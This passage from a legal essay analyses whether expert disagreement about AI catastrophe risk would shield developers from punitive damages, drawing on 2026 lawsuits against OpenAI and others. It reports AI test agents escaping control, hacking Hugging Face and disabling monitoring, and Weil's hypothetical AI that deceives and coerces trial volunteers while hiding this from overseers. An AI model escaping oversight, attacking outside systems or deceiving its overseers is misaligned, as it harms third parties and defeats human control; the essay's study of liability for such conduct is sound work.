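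Newport thinks an obvious precaution would be for OpenAI and Anthropic to stop developing agents like those in the summer's attacks, which had hacking tools and few safety checks and ran for days without supervision. He says this would have almost no effect on the companies' projected revenue. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document as saying that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, the precaution could be extremely expensive for Anthropic, whatever it did for everyone else.

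Anthropic also treats slowing down as useful only if the whole industry does it, according to Mowshowitz. One reasonable argument for this position is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But that argument does not apply to every precaution. If OpenAI keeps its test agents off the internet, those agents cannot attack Hugging Face, whatever Google or Meta does. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

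The dispute about probability may matter less than it seems when a precaution is cheap. If a safety measure would remove one-twentieth of the risk of extinction, someone who puts that risk at 20 percent thinks the measure lowers it by 1 percentage point, and someone who puts it at 1 percent thinks the measure lowers it by 0.05 points, or 1 in 2,000. With eight billion people alive, even the smaller reduction would save four million lives on average, so both should want the measure if it is cheap. But someone who believes the risk is 20 percent might still oppose a pause by one company if they thought it would only help a more reckless competitor. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about what to do, and people who disagree on the danger can want the same thing. Newport and Coxon, for example, seem to have very different views of superintelligence, yet both object to the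 companies' race to build more powerful systems.

Precautions against superintelligence itself are harder to judge. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet know how to align a superintelligent system, and Christiano expects humans to lose control of one if alignment does not improve. A developer that accepts both statements cannot claim its existing safeguards would be enough. It would have to argue that it will find better ones in time, or that someone else would build the system anyway, with less care.

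## Would expert disagreement defeat a punitive claim against an AI developer?

A developer sued after an AI disaster could argue that leading experts had disagreed about the danger, so it could not have consciously disregarded a known danger. No court has ruled on that argument. It would probably fail if the harm resembled something the developer's own models had already done, and would have a better chance if the disaster was of a new kind. In several states, though, the developer could defend itself more simply by showing that most experts thought such a disaster improbable.

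### What plaintiffs have asked for so far

The two most prominent AI lawsuits of November 2026 do not seek punitive damages. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. They sued under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs, who include Irreplaceable Education Fund, list the companies' own warnings and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Lawyers had already doubted, in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, that anyone could sue to prevent a catastrophe.

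On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices. Civil penalties also punish, but they are set by statute, and the state does not have to prove malice to win them.

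Other states sued OpenAI earlier. Florida sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. These mostly concern what OpenAI told parents and other users about safety, though Iowa added a claim about the testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

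The pending claims for punitive damages are mostly about chatbots and individual victims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, accuse OpenAI of conscious disregard for safety. A plaintiff suing as Doe seeks punitive damages because ChatGPT allegedly fed a stalker's delusions (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). By July, there were about two dozen suits over ChatGPT and self-harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers told a California judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In April, a federal judge barred Elon Musk from seeking punitive damages against OpenAI, but that case concerns an alleged fraud, not a dangerous product (Daily Journal, 2026, *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules*).

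The closest case to reach a verdict involved Tesla's Autopilot, software that helps a driver steer and keep speed. In 2019 a driver in Florida bent down to look for his phone, and his car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. A federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, and the company owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla denied any "reckless disregard for human life", but Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Stempel (2026). Tesla also argued, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, but that argument failed too.

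Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups. In July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had sued OpenAI the month before, asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia joined him. According to Electrek, the states mainly argue that excessive punitive damages deter innovation.

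The Tesla case offers little guidance on scientific disagreement because the company mainly blamed the driver. It is more useful as a warning that jurors may hear what a chief executive has told the public.

### The case for the developer

The spread of answers in the 2023 survey suggests that experts genuinely disagree about AI catastrophe. A developer trying to manufacture doubt, as the cigarette companies did, would not let its chief executive give reporters a figure as high as Amodei's 25 percent. The disagreement is therefore better evidence of honest uncertainty than the tobacco controversy was.

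A developer could add that outsiders can read the main arguments about superintelligence and that many are skeptical. The California Court of Appeal gave weight to a similar point in *Echeverria*, the talc case. The developer could also cite its published tests and safety policies as evidence that it believed its precautions would work, the kind of good-faith belief that protected Pittsburgh Corning in *Godwin*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also objected that California was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

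Experts also disagree about whether a pause by one company would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Honda won a similar argument in *Satcher* because leg guards might have injured riders. This disagreement is a good defense to a claim that the developer should have stopped building advanced AI, but it is irrelevant to a claim that the developer should have kept its test agents off the internet.

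### The case for the plaintiff

The plaintiff would first point out that the legal test concerns what the *developer* believed. If its leaders thought a disaster was 10 percent likely, it matters little that an outside expert thought the chance was nearly zero. A developer that pleads expert disagreement would have to persuade jurors that its chief executive did not mean what he said about the risk, or was talking about something else.

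The second of those answers could work. Amodei's 25 percent estimate covered many bad outcomes, and Hubinger said the risk from current models was low. Neither was estimating the chance that a particular product would hurt a particular person. Hubinger's post probably concerns a matter within his job at Anthropic, so the plaintiff could offer it as evidence against the company. Jurors would still have to decide whether the people who approved the product shared his belief.

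Most of the public dispute is about how large the risk is, not whether it exists. In a state where a small chance of enormous harm can be enough for punitive damages, a plaintiff might win even with a skeptic's estimate of the risk.

The developer may also know things that outside experts do not. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent. If the allegations are true, an expert who judged the danger of escape without OpenAI's internal records had weaker evidence than OpenAI, so the expert's doubt would be poor evidence of what OpenAI believed.

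### The tobacco pattern in reverse

The cigarette companies' public denials hid a high risk, so smokers' lawyers mainly had to prove that the companies knew about it. Lawyers suing over an AI catastrophe could use interviews and social media posts to prove much of what the developer's leaders believed, but the risk those leaders described may be too small to meet the legal test.

Openness about a danger makes a fraud claim against a developer harder to bring, since it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger that its chief executive discusses on television. It also weakens the inference of bad faith that judges drew from the asbestos makers' letters and the tobacco companies' secret laboratories.

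But a developer's openness about risks is also proof that it knew of them, and it does not justify going ahead. A warning excuses a company mainly when the people at risk can avoid the danger, as a parachute company's customers can. Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's tests, and nobody can opt out of a pandemic that an AI system helped to start.

The Raine case shows how a candid statement can be used as evidence. On August 26, 2025, the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), by the family's lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, treats this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw. It also cites a change in OpenAI's published test scores. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on some single-question safety tests, but when OpenAI later tested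 it over several exchanges, its score for handling requests about self-harm fell to 73.5 percent.

The blog post is weaker evidence than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI published it four months after Adam died and wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without saying when, so the post doesn't establish what OpenAI knew before his death. The later test scores don't either. The lawyers' better argument concerns OpenAI's rules for the chatbot. Until May 2024, the rules required it to refuse to discuss self-harm, but the new rules included an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". OpenAI made that change before Adam died, so the change can show what the company was thinking then. OpenAI could reply that the new rules also required the chatbot to offer crisis resources, and that refusing to talk to someone in distress can do harm too.

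A developer can also be candid about one danger and misleading about another. California alleges that OpenAI warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. If so, OpenAI was frank about what AI might do one day but, like the tobacco companies, falsely reassured the public, in its case about how well it was controlling its models. A jury would probably find that reassurance more damaging than anything OpenAI's leaders have said about a future AI catastrophe.

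On balance, a developer's public warnings about its own technology should help its defense if it acted on them and hurt its defense if it did not. Courts have good reason to preserve this distinction, because if a public risk estimate could justify punishment by itself, companies would stop publishing estimates and the public would know less about the danger.

### What would 0.1, 5 or 25 percent prove?

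As in the drug examples, *p* is the chance of disaster that the managers believed they were taking, and *c* is how sure the jurors are that the managers held that belief.

Suppose releasing a new model has some chance of causing a single disaster that would kill a million people, and the managers skipped a cheap safeguard that would have removed much of the danger. In the table, jurors are assumed to be certain of what the managers believed, so only *p* matters.

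| Formula | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable dangerous consequences" (California) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| "High probability of injury" (Minnesota) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| "Highly probable" harm (New York) | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| "Reasonably likely" to injure (North Carolina) | Not met | Doubtful | Arguable |
| "High degree of risk" (Restatement Second) | Doubtful | A question for the jury | Probably met |
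| "Extreme degree of risk", considering magnitude (Texas) | Arguable | Probably met | Met |
| Slight burden compared with the risk (Restatement Third) | Met | Met | Met |

On average, the disaster would kill 1,000 people at the lowest estimate and 250,000 at the highest. Yet under the first three formulas, a developer that believed the highest estimate would still escape punishment. Expert disagreement has nothing to do with this result. If every expert in the world agreed that the chance was 25 percent, the developer would have the same defense in California. (Maryland's rule does not fit in the table, because it depends on whether the company knew of a defect, whatever the odds of harm. A developer that knows its model disables monitoring may know of a defect even if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely.)

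Expert disagreement matters when it is unclear how large the managers believed the risk was. Suppose jurors are 95 percent sure that the managers put the risk at 0.1 percent or more, 80 percent sure that they put it at 5 percent or more, and 35 percent sure that they put it at 25 percent or more. If clear and convincing evidence means 75 percent certainty, the plaintiff has proved that the managers believed the risk was at least 5 percent, but not that they believed it was at least 25 percent. In a state that follows the Restatement (Second), that may be enough to reach a jury. If the managers had never stated an estimate and outside experts were split, the jurors might be only 60 percent sure about the 5 percent figure, and the plaintiff would have proved only that the managers believed the risk was at least 0.1 percent.

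A published estimate usually covers the whole industry over many years, so it does not translate directly into *p*. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year for a decade, and every release is equally dangerous. A 25 percent chance of catastrophe over the decade then works out to about 1 in 700 per release, and a 5 percent chance to about 1 in 3,900. An even split is unrealistic, because the people who worry most expect later, more powerful models to pose most of the danger. A developer sued over an early model could fairly say that its leader's alarming estimate was mostly about models that did not exist yet.

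### A break-in like the ones the developer has already seen

If a developer's test agents escaped again in 2027 and broke into another company's systems, expert disagreement about extinction would give the developer almost no protection. The relevant danger is that agents will escape and hack someone, and several developers have reported that theirs did.

The developer's own records could also supply a usable estimate of the risk. If agents had broken into outside systems in 20 of its last 400 tests of this kind, each new test would carry about a 5 percent risk. Over another 50 tests, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 92 percent, high enough to count as "probable." The developer could object, as drug makers do, that the court should look at one test at a time. That objection is weaker here because the same managers decided to run the whole series.

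A victim who was physically hurt would have a harder time winning punitive damages. If one break-in in ten affected something that people's lives depend on, such as a hospital, the chance of at least one such break-in during the 50 tests would be about 22 percent. The developer could argue that it expected break-ins but not deaths. In California that argument might defeat the claim, unless the plaintiff could show that the agents had been targeting hospitals.

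The developer's response to the earlier incidents would probably decide the case. A developer that had isolated its tests, watched them closely and still suffered an escape could show a good-faith belief in its precautions, while one that had changed little would resemble a drug maker that keeps receiving letters from doctors and does not update its warning. The July attack is a closer case, because the warning signs that some of OpenAI's staff had seen may not have reached its leaders. If they did not, OpenAI could avoid punitive damages in a state that counts only what senior managers knew, as New York did in the MER/29 litigation.

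### Mass harm by a route that experts had disputed

Suppose that a terrorist group uses an AI model to help make a pathogen that kills 50,000 people. Before the attack, some experts had warned that such models could give amateurs real help. Others had said that the hard part was laboratory skill, which a chatbot could not supply. The developer's managers thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model would make a real difference and, if it did, a 10 percent chance of a successful attack. They were taking a 3 percent risk of 50,000 deaths, or 1,500 deaths on average.

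Expert disagreement would help this developer a good deal because it makes the managers' 30 percent estimate look honest. The 3 percent figure would not meet the standards for punitive damages in California, Minnesota or New York. But in Texas, or in a state that adopts the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff would have a real chance of winning punitive damages, especially if the developer had left out a cheap filter for dangerous biological questions.

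A general statement that AI poses "biorisk" would not prove much more. Courts have refused to award punitive damages against a pharmacy chain that knew only that wrongly filled prescriptions can hurt people, and a developer could likewise argue that it knew of a general hazard without knowing that this model would contribute to it. OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense concerns one user's intentions, so it does not depend on whether scientists agree.

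The developer could lose its protection through its own testing. If it had privately found that the model helped amateurs complete the difficult laboratory steps, the outside experts were arguing about a question it had already answered. It could also lose protection if it had canceled that test because it feared the result. In either case, the plaintiff might prove that the managers really put the chance that the model made a difference well above 30 percent. But even certainty on that point would raise *p* only to 10 percent, which is still not "probable". In California, proof of concealment might help the plaintiff more than proof of the odds, since the court in *Pilliod* let Monsanto's efforts to manage the science support a punitive award without proof that it believed Roundup probably caused cancer.

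### Leaders who sincerely doubt the danger

A developer's leaders might think talk of AI catastrophe is nonsense. In Pennsylvania and Maryland, sincere doubt is close to a complete defense, even if it is unreasonable. Expert disagreement helps this kind of developer most because it makes the doubt believable. If several respected computer scientists thought the danger was imaginary, jurors could easily accept that an executive did too.

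The Restatement (Third) seems stricter, since it covers people who miss a risk that would be obvious to others in their position. But a risk that experts dispute is hard to call obvious. Real jurors might be less forgiving than the law, as most participants in Viscusi's carmaker experiment were. The developer might then have to wait for a judge to apply the rule.

The plaintiff would look for evidence that the doubt was insincere. An executive who mocks the idea of extinction in public but buys extra insurance against it, or who tells engineers not to run a test because of what they might find, will struggle to claim ignorance. Doubt about one risk also doesn't show ignorance of another. Someone can reject the idea of superintelligence and still know that current agents break into computers, as Cal Newport's writing shows.

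This outcome is uncomfortable because a developer that worries about AI is more exposed to punishment than one that dismisses the danger, even if both release the same model. In the long run, that rewards companies for choosing optimistic leaders. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil conceded that the threat of liability does little to make a doubter careful. His example was Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an executive who doubts the danger would have to convince an insurer, whose business is to be cautious.

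### Punishing a catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil also proposed that courts or legislatures stop requiring malice or recklessness, which would avoid the question of what the developer believed. He wrote that malice or recklessness is "unlikely to be provable in most cases of AI harm", though the break-ins of 2026 have since made proof easier for that kind of harm. He argued that compensation cannot deter the worst disasters, because the company would go bankrupt before it had paid, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working courts, so the only time to make a developer pay for such a risk is after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

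Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil would set punitive damages highest when preventing the small accident would also have helped prevent the large one. Otherwise, a developer could learn to avoid embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

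The obvious objection is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In Weil's example, an estimate of 0.2 percent leads to $2 billion in punitive damages, 0.02 percent leads to $200 million, and 2 percent leads to $20 billion. Experts disagree by at least that much. Dropping the malice requirement would therefore not remove expert disagreement from the trial. The parties would argue about the true size of the risk instead of what the managers believed, and disagreement hurts the plaintiff more on that question.

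Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but offers several replies. He argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down, and a regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong. Jurors would know more, because a particular system would already have failed in a particular way. Their question would also be narrower than the one in the surveys. Weil told Filan that they would need to estimate only the risk the developer should have foreseen in deploying that system, not the overall chance of human extinction. Each side would call experts, as in other trials. He argued that the jurors' figures could be quite inaccurate as long as they were not "systematically biased in one direction or the other".

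The comparison with regulators is persuasive, since a legislator who bans a model on a bad estimate can do as much damage as a jury. The last reply is much weaker, because there is good evidence of a systematic bias. Hindsight nearly doubled people's estimates in the railroad experiment. If jurors doubled the 0.2 percent in Weil's example, they would add $2 billion to the award. A court could reduce the problem by asking experts to estimate the risk from the developer's pre-accident records, though they would know about the accident too.

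Weil's version also raises a fairness problem, because it would work more like a charge for taking a risk but still carry the stigma of punitive damages. If the purpose is to charge for risk, a legislature should probably create the charge under another name. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make the change themselves, but he prefers legislation because developers would know the rule before making their decisions.

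Under present law, a plaintiff would almost certainly not get Weil's $2 billion, because it is 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios that the U.S. Supreme Court usually allows. At nine to one, the limit would be $90 million, whether the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent or 25 percent. Under *Williams*, jurors may weigh the danger to people outside the case but may not punish a company directly for injuring them, so it would be odd to allow punishment for injuries that nobody suffered. Expert disagreement would therefore be a strong argument against adding a separate sum for the catastrophe, but a weaker one against using the near miss to justify a larger award within the usual limits.

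Weil recognized that his plan depends on small accidents coming first. If they are rare, developers will not expect to pay and will take too much risk. The events of 2026 are encouraging in that respect, since the models caused several limited incidents within a few months. They also show how hard it would be to calculate damages. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Weil's rule, the jury would need to know how likely the same agents were to do something far worse, and the outside investigators did not examine that.
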